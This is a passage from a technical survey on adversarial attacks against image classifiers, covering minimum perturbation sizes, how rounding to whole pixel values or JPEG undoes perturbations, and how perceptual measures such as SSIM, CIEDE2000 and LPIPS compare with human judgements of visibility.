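This is the root-mean-square pixel value. If that value is 0.5, the distance is about 0.5 for an image of any size. A distance of 0.5 is a root-mean-square change of 2.3 levels out of 255 per value on a CIFAR-10 image, and a third of a level on a 224 by 224 colour image.

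From 2020 on, theorists proved that random fully connected networks also have adversarial images at about this distance. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) extended the result to convolutional networks, which most work on image attacks has used. They proved that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the predicted class. The upper limit on the step's $L_2$ length depends on the network's depth and activation function but not on image size. For images with few values near zero, this limit matches the formula above up to a constant factor.

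The proof is easiest to follow for an attack that takes many tiny steps. With high probability, the output is at most a constant $a$ in absolute value, and its gradient has length at least $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays at least $2C/3$. Following the gradient for that distance changes the output by at least $(2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so the output changes sign and the predicted class changes.

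The theorem assumes two classes, independent Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and a large enough image. The number of channels must not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which rules out ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU. The largest limitation is that the theorem covers only untrained networks. Training can change the minimum substantially, as the fourfold increase from adversarial training showed. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so it predicts how the minimum scales with image size but doesn't give a value to compare with an attack's result.

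### What the attack frontier can stand in for

For most networks in public rankings, the best available estimate of the true minimum is the attack frontier, the smallest distortion that any attack in a pool finds for each image. The frontier is good enough for comparing attacks on the same network and images. If an attack needs a distortion of 0.30 on an image where the frontier is 0.25, it certainly missed a smaller adversarial perturbation, whatever the true minimum is. The frontier also gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy.

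An attack can match the frontier and still be far from the minimum. If the true distance is 0.20 and every attack in the pool stops at 0.25, an attack at 0.25 receives the top score. More queries bring an ensemble closer to its pool's frontier, but they cannot correct a weakness that all the attacks share. All the attacks in Scionis and colleagues' pool follow gradients, so the same poor local minimum may trap several of them.

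Comparisons between networks are riskier. Suppose the frontier is 2% above the true minimum on one network and 20% above it on another. If the measured distances are 0.51 and 0.54, the second network appears more robust, but the true distances are 0.50 and 0.45. The small average gaps that Marro and Lombardi found suggest that errors of this size are uncommon on small networks. On larger ones, certified bounds could settle which network is more robust only if the verifier proved that the first network's minimum is above 0.54 or that the second's is above 0.51. Neither is true in this example.

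## Rounding to whole pixel values

The attacks and solvers described so far treat a pixel value as any real number between 0 and 1, but image files usually store whole numbers, so saving an adversarial image means rounding its pixel values. Rounding changes the image slightly, and the classifier may then label it correctly again. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) mention in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* that many users of attack software have asked online why their adversarial images stopped working after they saved them.

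### What rounding does to a perturbation

The original image's pixel values are whole numbers, so rounding the altered image is the same as rounding the perturbation. A change of 2.3 levels becomes 2, and a change of 0.3 becomes 0.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, calculated the effect on $L_2$ distortion. When the changes are much larger than one level, the rounding error for each value lies anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2 with equal probability, whatever the change was. The mean square of such an error is 1/12. A perturbation with norm $\rho$ (in levels) and $n$ values therefore has an expected squared norm after rounding of

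$$\mathbb{E}(D^2) = \rho^2 + \frac{n}{12}.$$

For a 224 by 224 colour image, $n/12$ is 12,544, and its square root is 112 levels, or 0.44 on the 0–1 scale. Rounding would increase a perturbation at the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0 to only 3.03.

The formula fails for small perturbations, because any change below half a level disappears completely. To cover this case, Bonnet and colleagues assumed that the perturbation points in a random direction, so that the individual changes roughly follow a bell curve. This gives the following averages, with all sizes in levels:

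| Root-mean-square change before rounding | Values still changed after rounding | Root-mean-square change after rounding | Prediction of the $n/12$ formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | fewer than one in a million | under 0.001 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 62% | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Below about 0.28 levels, rounding makes the perturbation smaller, and at 0.1 levels it usually restores the original photograph exactly.

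Real perturbations do not point in random directions. FGSM, for example, changes every value by the same amount, so rounding affects them all in the same way. A step below half a level rounds to zero, and a step of 0.6 levels rounds up to a full level.

Rounding is less of a problem for attacks with the customary $L_\infty$ budgets, which are whole numbers of levels. A change of at most eight levels can't round to more than eight. Rounding also has no effect on changes that already equal plus or minus the full budget. *GreedyPixel* (2025) found that 70% of the changes were this size in 1,000 adversarial images that AutoAttack made with a budget of 4/255.

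### How many adversarial images survive

Carlini and Wagner knew about the problem in 2016. They rounded their images, changed one value at a time to repair any attack that rounding had broken, and counted only the attacks that still succeeded. They expected rounding to make the adversarial images only slightly worse, but thought the effect mattered because their perturbations were so small.

Bu and colleagues found that the effect could be severe. They analysed 35 published methods, including some verifiers, and concluded that rounding could undo the results of 29. They then ran 20 public tools with default settings, and 14 lost successes. The table gives some of the results:

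| Tool | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, $L_2$ | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 28% |
| The 2013 penalty method of Szegedy's group | 100% | 77% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver | 42% | 0% |

The table can't be used to rank the tools, because they attacked different networks and only some aimed at a particular wrong label. Rounding did not affect iterated FGSM's results because it changes pixel values in whole levels.

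The last row is from MNIST and the others are from ImageNet. An exact solver's result lies on the decision boundary, so even slight rounding can return it to the original class. The lower bounds that verifiers prove still hold for image files, because a proof that covers every real-valued image within some distance also covers every image file within that distance. But the smallest adversarial perturbation that can be stored in a file can be larger than the exact minimum over real numbers.

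The rounding method also matters. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After rounding to the nearest whole number, 24% of the adversarial images still worked. When they dropped the fraction instead, 89% did, even though this causes larger rounding errors. This is probably because dropping the fraction erases small increases but enlarges small decreases to a full level. For example, if the attack lowers a value from 120 to 119.8, rounding to the nearest whole number restores 120, while dropping the fraction gives 119.

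Zhu and colleagues' own method uses the gradient to round each value in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. After this rounding, 99% of the adversarial images still fooled the classifier. However, the method doesn't account for distortion, so it can enlarge changes that the attack doesn't need.

### Weighing distortion against the classifier's loss

Bonnet and colleagues had already found a way to limit that distortion in 2020. Their method runs after any white-box attack. For each pixel value it considers only two options, the whole number just above the attack's result and the one just below, and it chooses between them by minimising

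$$\lVert\text{perturbation after rounding}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \times \text{loss}.$$

The loss here is the probability of the true class minus the probability of the wrong class that the attack was moving the image toward. If the loss is negative, the attack has succeeded. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for a lower loss.

With $n$ values there are about $2^n$ combinations, far too many to try. The method therefore treats the loss as linear near the attack's result, which lets it decide each value separately. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss for one value, and let the two options be a total change of $k$ or $k-1$ levels. Choosing $k$ instead of $k-1$ adds $k^2 - (k-1)^2 = 2k-1$ to the squared distortion and about $g$ to the loss. The method chooses $k$ if

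$$2k - 1 + \lambda g \le 0.$$

Suppose the attack raised a value by 0.3 levels and the gradient is −0.002. This can be rounded to 0 or 1. Choosing 1 adds 1 to the squared distortion and lowers the loss by 0.002, so it is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is at least 500. If the attack had raised the value by 2.3 levels, rounding to 3 instead of 2 would add 5, and $\lambda$ would have to be at least 2,500.

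When $\lambda$ is zero, the method always picks the option closer to the original, which cancels any perturbation whose changes are all below one level. When $\lambda$ is very large, only the sign of the gradient matters, as in Zhu and colleagues' method. The best value lies between these extremes and differs from image to image. For about a quarter of the pixel values, one option is better for both distortion and loss, so $\lambda$ makes no difference. Each remaining pixel value switches options at its own value of $\lambda$. The method sorts these switching points and uses binary search to find the smallest $\lambda$ that gives a wrong label.

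The search checks each candidate on the real network because the linear estimate of the loss was often poor for ordinary networks. The method needs one gradient and at most 18 forward passes per ImageNet picture. The result may not be optimal, since the real loss may not fall steadily as $\lambda$ rises.

### Results on 1,000 photographs

Bonnet and colleagues tested the method on the 1,000 ImageNet pictures from the 2017 contest. The classifiers were ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and a version of ResNet-50 adversarially trained with $L_2$ perturbations. They labelled 84.1%, 92.7% and 69.1% of the unaltered pictures correctly, respectively. The attacks were FGSM, iterated FGSM, an $L_2$ version of PGD and Carlini–Wagner, all with ample iterations. In the success curves, distortion is the root-mean-square change per value.

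Without rounding, Carlini–Wagner performed best on ResNet-18, followed by PGD, iterated FGSM and FGSM, which is the usual order. Rounding pixel values to the nearest whole number severely weakened all four attacks. FGSM, for example, changed almost no classifications until the distortion reached one full pixel level, when it changed almost all of them.

With the new method, the curves were close to those without rounding. The three stronger attacks did slightly worse, while FGSM did better, with a success rate about 10 percentage points higher at a distortion of 0.4 levels. FGSM probably gained because the method computes a fresh gradient and can drop the changes that help least. The order of the attacks stayed the same, but the gaps between them became tiny. So on an undefended network, a better attack loses much of its advantage when the result has to be an image file.

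The robustly trained network required much larger perturbations, and there Carlini–Wagner and PGD remained clearly ahead of the two FGSM attacks. Bonnet and colleagues also give results for four photographs that they attacked with PGD, chosen from the cases where the perturbation of the robust network's image was easiest to see. Each cell gives the distortion in levels and whether the saved image fooled the network:

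| Photograph | ResNet-50, nearest rounding | ResNet-50, new method | Robust ResNet-50, nearest rounding | Robust ResNet-50, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23, no | 0.32, yes | 7.16, no | 6.91, yes |
| Baseball | 0.31, no | 0.51, yes | 9.84, no | 9.68, yes |
| Zebra | 0.33, no | 0.42, yes | 9.09, yes | 8.79, yes |
| School bus | 0.33, no | 0.45, yes | 12.06, no | 11.82, yes |

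On the ordinary network, the attack needs more distortion for the image to stay adversarial when it is saved with whole pixel values. On the robust network, rounding to the nearest value changes the size of a seven-level perturbation by only about 0.1%, yet it made three of the four attacks fail. The attack had presumably left these images so close to the decision boundary that a little noise returned them to the right class. The new method kept all four images adversarial and reduced the distortion.

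### The ranking at 100 gradients

In a second comparison, Bonnet and colleagues limited each attack to 100 gradients per image and included DDN, which can round its image after every iteration. The other attacks used the new rounding method. Carlini–Wagner and PGD performed about equally, though on the robust network Carlini–Wagner was slightly better at low distortions and PGD was better at distortions of four levels or more. DDN did worse than both, and on the ordinary ResNet-50 it did worse even than iterated FGSM.

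DDN's trouble with rounding is surprising for an attack that came first under $L_2$ in AttackBench. It arises because DDN adjusts the length of the perturbation in small steps, and rounding to the nearest whole pixel value then changes that length unpredictably. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with Boundary Projection, and solved it by rescaling each sideways step until the rounded result had the intended length.

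Bonnet and colleagues adapted their own rounding method to DDN by choosing $\lambda$ at each iteration so that the rounded perturbation had the length set by DDN's schedule. The search for $\lambda$ required no extra forward passes. This version did best. Running DDN without rounding and applying the new method once at the end came second, and the original DDN came last. DDN's low rank was therefore largely due to its rounding. With better rounding, Bonnet and colleagues considered Carlini–Wagner, PGD and DDN about equally efficient.

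### Saving as JPEG

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients, from coarse shading to fine detail. It then divides each coefficient by a number from a table and stores the result rounded to a whole number. If the table entry is 10, a coefficient of 37 is stored as 4 and becomes 40 when a program opens the picture. The entries are largest for fine detail, so JPEG can erase much larger changes than rounding to whole pixel values does.

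In *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (2022), Bonnet, Furon and Bas extended their method to JPEG and added a way to control the largest change to any value. They report that their rounding adds no distortion and that the resulting JPEG files also challenge defences based on JPEG compression.

Those defences compress every picture before classifying it, to try to remove the perturbation. Rounding also blocks ordinary gradient attacks, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts how Shin and Song completely bypassed such a defence by replacing JPEG with a version that has usable gradients. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) proposes that the attacker also choose the perturbation to make it harder to detect statistically.

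### Whether an attacker needs whole numbers

One objection is that an attacker with full access to a network could feed it real numbers directly. The 2017 contest assumed this. Its organisers suggested that an attacker might upload a PNG file designed to make the software misread it.

Bonnet and colleagues reply that this confuses the attacker's copy of the classifier with the target. Someone who knows how a social network's classifier works can build a copy and give it any input, but to fool the original they must upload a file that the site accepts. Most classifiers rescale the pixel values, but each value can still take only 256 levels. Some also crop and resize the picture, which produces other fractions, but this happens after the upload, when the attacker can no longer change the values.

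They add that an attacker who could inject arbitrary numbers would have no reason to keep them between 0 and 1, as nearly all attacks do. A malformed file would be an attack on the program that opens images, which is a different security problem. A defender could also block most published attacks simply by checking whether the input consists of whole pixel values.

The reply is convincing for attacks through uploaded 8-bit files, but some formats are more precise. Zhu and colleagues note that PNG can store 16-bit values, and TIFF and OpenEXR can store fractions. If a service accepted 16-bit files and kept the full precision, each rounding step would be 257 times smaller. The reply also matters less to researchers who only want to know how close a network's decision boundary is, since the boundary can lie between whole pixel values.

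### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Bonnet and colleagues found that 22 of 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer vision conferences in 2019 produced real-valued images. Two of the other three concerned attacks on physical objects, and the third introduced DDN.

Scionis and colleagues (2026) measure distances between real-valued images in their large comparison, without rounding. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, also define their limits and measurements for pixel values between 0 and 1. They limited how much $L_1$ attacks could change any single value. On ordinarily trained networks, the attacks kept at least 95% of their success with limits between 2 and 32 levels, depending on the attack and network. Such limits spread the perturbation over more values, with smaller changes to each, so rounding is more likely to matter.

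*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measures perturbations after saving the images with 8 bits per value. All 120,000 attacked images stayed within the $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, but 7,370 of them (6.1%) were identical to the originals. The search had found nothing useful in 328 of these cases, and rounding had erased the perturbation in the other 7,042.

Rounding would have little effect on the average perturbation size in Scionis and colleagues' comparison, because the networks are defended. At the customary $L_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, rounding would increase the norm by only about 0.8%. However, the best attacks often differ by less than that, and rounding can return an image very close to the decision boundary to its true class, however large the perturbation is. The order of the leading attacks could therefore change if the comparison used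 saved image files.

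## Measuring whether people can see the change

Norms don't depend on where in a picture the changes are. Suppose an attacker picks a square of 50 by 50 pixels in a photograph of a meadow under a blue sky, and raises or lowers each of its 7,500 colour values at random by eight levels out of 255. The $L_2$ norm of this perturbation is $8 \times \sqrt{7{,}500}$, or 693 levels, which is 2.7 on the 0–1 scale. This norm and the others are the same whether the square is in the grass or the sky. But the perturbation disappears in the grass, where neighbouring pixels already differ by dozens of levels, and shows up as a patch of grain in the sky, where neighbours differ by about one level.

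Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* that textured areas and contours can hide a strong signal, while flat areas show almost any change. Designers of digital watermarks have long used this effect.

### Small norms and similar images

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp-norm distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike.

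Rotations and shifts support the first claim. A slightly rotated or shifted photograph looks the same, but most of its pixels have taken on the values of nearby pixels. In two CIFAR-10 examples, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the $L_2$ norm was at least 15.8 and the largest change was at least 0.87. These are about 30 times the customary budgets. An attack limited to small norms cannot find such images.

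To test the second claim, Sharif and colleagues ran online studies with 399 people, who each sorted 25 images into ten classes. One group saw original images and another saw ordinary adversarial images. A third group saw images altered to mislead people as well as the network, with perturbations of about the same norm. For the $L_0$ study, a researcher edited digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels. The table shows how often people chose the right class:

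| Norm and dataset | Size of the perturbation | Originals | Ordinary adversarial images | Images altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $L_2$, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The $L_0$ result is the strongest, because published attacks on these digits changed a similar share of the pixels. The other two perturbations are much larger than those in most comparisons of attacks. An $L_2$ norm of 6 is 12 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might not be misled at lower limits. They also tested whether people still recognised the object, which is easier than noticing a change.

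Visibility also depends on image size. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) shows examples in which $L_1$ attacks leave obvious stray pixels on CIFAR images, while similar sparse changes are much harder to see in large ImageNet photographs.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, dates from 2004 and compares two images one small window at a time. For a window with mean values $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ in the two images, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

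$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}.$$

The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the second factors compare contrast and pattern. The constants prevent division by numbers close to zero, and are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and is 1 for identical images.

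In the example above, the perturbation has a variance of 64 and leaves the mean unchanged. If the sky has a standard deviation of one level, SSIM there is $(2 + 58.5)/(1 + 65 + 58.5)$, or 0.49. If the grass has a standard deviation of 30 levels, SSIM there is $(1{,}800 + 58.5)/(900 + 964 + 58.5)$, or 0.97. SSIM therefore differs between the two cases, even though every norm of the perturbation is the same in both.

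SSIM can also misjudge how similar two images look to people. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between a small photograph of a horse and a slightly transformed copy. But when they swapped the faces of two actors, the SSIM between the two portraits was 0.95, higher than the 0.87 between the original portrait and a copy with added noise.

### Colour difference

CIEDE2000 is a formula from the International Commission on Illumination for how different two colours look. It converts each colour to lightness ($L$), chroma ($C$, how vivid the colour is) and hue ($H$), and combines the differences:

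$$\Delta E = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}.$$

The weights $S_L$, $S_C$, $S_H$ and $R_T$ come from experiments with people and depend on the colours. For example, $S_C$ is 1 plus 0.045 times the average chroma, so a chroma difference of 3 counts as 2.8 for colours close to grey but as 0.65 for vivid colours with a chroma of 80. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, people generally can't see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

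Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, illustrate why this matters for attacks. They added the same random noise of up to 15 levels to a patch of solid bright green, once in the green channel and once in the blue. The noise was visible only in the green channel.

CIEDE2000 compares each pixel only with its counterpart in the other image, so it doesn't account for changes being harder to see in a texture such as grass. SSIM computed on a greyscale copy doesn't account for changes being harder to see in vivid colours.

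### Learned distance

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, compares how an image classifier responds to two pictures. At each layer, a convolutional network produces a grid of positions, each with a list of activations. In the version that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) use in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, the computation has three steps:

1. Run both images through the same network and record the activations at several layers.
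2. Scale the list at each position to length 1, then divide it by the square root of the number of positions in that layer.
3. Join all the lists into one vector $\phi(x)$ per image, and take the distance $\lVert\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\rVert_2$.

Suppose a layer has two activations per position, and a perturbation changes them from (3, 4) to (4, 3) everywhere. After scaling, these become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the distance is 0.28. If only a quarter of the positions change, the distance is 0.14. Doubling every activation in the layer would not change the distance.

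The original version of LPIPS also learns a weight for each activation from human judgements, and it sums squared differences without taking a square root. The same LPIPS limit may therefore mean different things in different papers.

### Attacks that minimise a perceptual measure

An attacker can put any of these measures in place of a norm if it has a usable gradient. Zhao and colleagues did this with colour difference in an attack called PerC-C&W. It is the Carlini–Wagner attack with a different distortion term, the square root of the sum of squared $\Delta E$ values over all pixels. They tested it on 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, with nine penalty weights and 1,000 steps for each:

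| | Carlini–Wagner | PerC-C&W |
|---|---|---|
| Mean $L_2$ norm | 0.92 | 1.22 |
| Largest change, in levels | 8.5 | 15.6 |
| Total colour difference | 114 | 68 |

Both attacks always succeeded. The colour difference fell by 41%, while the $L_2$ norm rose by a third and the largest change by 84%. Zhao and colleagues' 2020 supplement contains a second set of results, with smaller perturbations throughout, in which the colour difference fell by 39% and the $L_2$ norm rose by 37%. An AttackBench-style ranking by $L_2$ would put PerC-C&W behind the attack it was designed to improve.

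At these sizes, the new attack's changes are probably only modestly harder to see. Dividing the totals by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a root-mean-square $\Delta E$ of 0.38 for the original attack and 0.23 for the new one. Both are well below the visibility limit of 1, although individual pixels can exceed it. Zhao and colleagues also expect little difference for small perturbations. They recommend the method mainly for attacks meant to cause a confident mistake, which need larger changes.

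PerC-C&W also needs many steps. With only three penalty weights and 100 steps each, it reduced the colour difference by 6% and more than doubled the $L_2$ norm. A faster version, PerC-AL, has no penalty weight. It follows the gradient of the classification loss while the classifier still labels the image correctly, then switches to the gradient that reduces colour difference whenever the label is wrong. It also rounds the image to whole pixel values after every step.

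Zhang and colleagues took a different route in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* and made the perturbation follow the texture of the picture. They give each pair of neighbouring pixels $i$ and $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$, which is large if the two have similar colours in the original. A raw perturbation $z$ then becomes the smoothed perturbation $r$ that minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\lVert \hat r_i - \hat r_j\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert r - z\rVert^2,$$

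where $\hat r_i$ is the change at pixel $i$ divided by the square root of that pixel's total weight. The first term penalises different changes to similar neighbours, and the second keeps the result close to $z$. For ImageNet photographs, they set $\alpha$ to 0.997. In the sky the weights are large, so the grain becomes a faint, even tint. In the grass they are small, and the noise can stay.

They added this smoothing to every step of the Carlini–Wagner attack and, more crudely, to the gradient in an $L_2$ version of PGD. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean $L_2$ norm over successful attacks:

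| Attack | Inception V3 | ResNet V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 99%, 4.91 | 99%, 9.84 |
| Carlini–Wagner, smoothed | 99%, 3.00 | 98%, 5.99 |
| PGD | 100%, 1.80 | 100%, 3.63 |
| PGD, smoothed | 96%, 2.10 | 93%, 4.80 |

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the smoothed Carlini–Wagner attack produced lower distortion than the ordinary one, since they had added a constraint. But a constraint can't reduce the true minimum, because the ordinary attack could also have used any smooth perturbation. The ordinary attack must have stopped far from the minimum, and unsmoothed PGD did find smaller perturbations than either version. The effect of smoothing on PGD is more typical: it increased the norm by 17% to 32% and caused a few more failures. On an adversarially trained Inception V3, smoothing cut the success rate from 95% to 75% for Carlini–Wagner and from 100% to 69% for PGD.

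In one picture, smoothing raised the norm of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation from 3.64 to 4.59, but the perturbation remained invisible even after a filter exaggerated local differences in the image. The same filter exposed the patterns that ordinary attacks leave. Smoothing works less well on pictures with large flat areas, where few smooth perturbations also change the classifier's output. On a photograph with flat stripes, smoothed PGD needed a norm of 31.8, compared with 2.8 without smoothing.

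Both of these methods look for small changes. Laidlaw and colleagues instead designed fixed-budget attacks, with a limit on LPIPS and none on any norm. Their stronger one, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), maximises

$$\Big(\max_{i \ne y} f_i(x') - f_y(x')\Big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \lVert\phi(x') - \phi(x)\rVert_2 - \varepsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows outside it. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ as it searches, and a final step brings the image back within the budget if necessary.

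Removing the limit on norms made the attack much more effective. A network trained to resist $L_2$ attacks on 100 ImageNet classes classified 41% of images correctly under an $L_2$ attack and 0.5% under LPA, with budgets at which people noticed the changes about equally often.

### Studies with people

Many papers on attacks include a small test with viewers. In *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020), for example, 10 volunteers looked at each pair of images for two seconds and rated the altered one. Larger studies include a laboratory experiment by Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, and an online one by Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*. The large studies asked people to do different things:

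| Study | Participants | What they saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | 399 | One image | Which of ten classes it belonged to |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Online workers, 14,000 answers | Two images in turn, one second each | Whether they were the same |
| Fezza and colleagues | 18 | Original and altered image side by side | How visible and annoying the damage was |
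| Fazlija and colleagues | 346 | One image without its original | Whether someone had modified it |

Fezza and colleagues altered 12 photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, which gave 360 images. They compared the average ratings with three norms and 15 measures of image fidelity. The table gives some of the results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The linear correlation is for scores passed through a fitted curve, and the rank correlation depends only on the order:

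| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| $L_2$ | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| $L_0$ | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

They conclude that norms are unsuitable, but their numbers support this mainly for $L_\infty$. Only MAD ranked the images better than $L_2$ did. PSNR is the $L_2$ distortion per value on a reversed logarithmic scale, so for images of the same size its rank correlation is identical to that of $L_2$. Its higher linear correlation comes from a better curve fit, not from additional information about what people see.

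The correlations are also high because the perturbations varied widely in strength. The budgets for FGSM ran from 0.002 to 0.4, or from half a pixel level to 102 levels. Almost any sensible measure can distinguish perturbations that differ this much. Comparing minimum-norm attacks usually requires judging which of two faint perturbations is more visible, which is harder.

Laidlaw and colleagues included attacks that bend or recolour images. Norms assign very different distances to these changes than to added noise, even when people notice both equally often. LPIPS matched people's answers much better. With AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, as the measuring network, the correlation between mean LPIPS and the share of people who answered "different" was 0.94. Even an untrained network gave a distance that followed people's answers better than $L_2$ did. The correlation uses averages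 over groups of images, one group for each attack and strength, so it doesn't show that LPIPS can rank individual images.

Fazlija and colleagues did test individual images, with much worse results. They studied attacks that have no limit on any norm and are supposed to look natural. Three change colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to redraw parts of the picture. The target was a ResNet-50 trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real):

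| Attack | Method | Success against the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

A study with too few participants can find no significant difference between two sets of ratings even when they differ. Fazlija and colleagues therefore required evidence that the mean ratings were within 0.2 points of each other. All six attacks failed this test, with gaps of 1.1 to 2.7 points. A seventh, which makes its images using several substitute networks, also failed, with a gap of 1.0. The robust target probably made the changes more visible, since it takes a larger change to fool a robust network.

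They then compared the ratings of individual images with 15 measures, including SSIM and LPIPS. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, was the best overall. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and below 0.15 for the other four attacks. SSIM's correlation for SemanticAdv was only 0.07.

Noise in the ratings explains part of the gap between these correlations and the earlier ones. Natural Color Fool had 3,050 ratings for 1,839 images, fewer than two per image, so even a perfect measure would have correlated poorly with them. But AdvPP had about ten ratings per image, and no measure's correlation exceeded 0.10 there. The question participants were asked also matters, because the 15 measures compare an altered image with its original, which the participants never saw. A car changed from red to blue may look real despite differing greatly from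 the original, while a small smear across a face looks wrong at once.

According to Fezza and colleagues, MAD is the best choice for noise-like perturbations of widely varying strength. LPIPS with AlexNet is the best choice for comparing different types of attack. The two have not been compared on equal terms, because the laboratory study did not include LPIPS. No measure was reliable for judging whether a single altered image looks real.

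A *SCOOTER*-style study costs about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate the images for at most about $5 per attack. The model gave negative ratings to about 90% of the altered images from four of the attacks, but to only 29% of those from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot.

### Fooling the measure itself

LPIPS relies on a neural network such as AlexNet, and these attacks fool neural networks. The network may respond strongly to a change that nobody can see, or barely respond to an obvious one. An attacker who minimises LPIPS has a reason to find obvious changes that the network barely responds to.

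The mathematics of another attack by Laidlaw and colleagues, Perceptual PGD, makes the danger explicit. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$, a small step $\delta$ changes LPIPS by about $\lVert J\delta\rVert_2$. The step that raises the loss most for a given LPIPS is proportional to

$$(J^\top J)^{-1}\,\nabla_x L.$$

The inverse enlarges the changes to which the measuring network responds least. Suppose two changes of equal size raise the loss equally, but one adds 1 to LPIPS and the other only 0.1. The formula gives the second change 100 times the weight of the first, so nearly the whole step goes in the second direction, and the perturbation can be about ten times larger for the same LPIPS. If people are also insensitive to that direction, the larger perturbation is still hard to see, but otherwise the attack produces a visible change with a low LPIPS score.

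An attack can also exploit SSIM and CIEDE2000 by optimising them directly, because both are fixed formulas with gradients. A low distortion score is then weak evidence that people can't see the change. A second measure is a better check, provided it doesn't miss the same visible changes as the first.

Laidlaw and colleagues made the most direct check by showing the optimised images to people. The correlation of 0.94 includes images from LPA and Perceptual PGD at three strengths each, so neither attack exploited AlexNet's blind spots enough to break the overall pattern. A longer search or a larger budget might do so, and a new attack that minimises LPIPS would need its own test with viewers.

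## Measuring the statistical trace of the change

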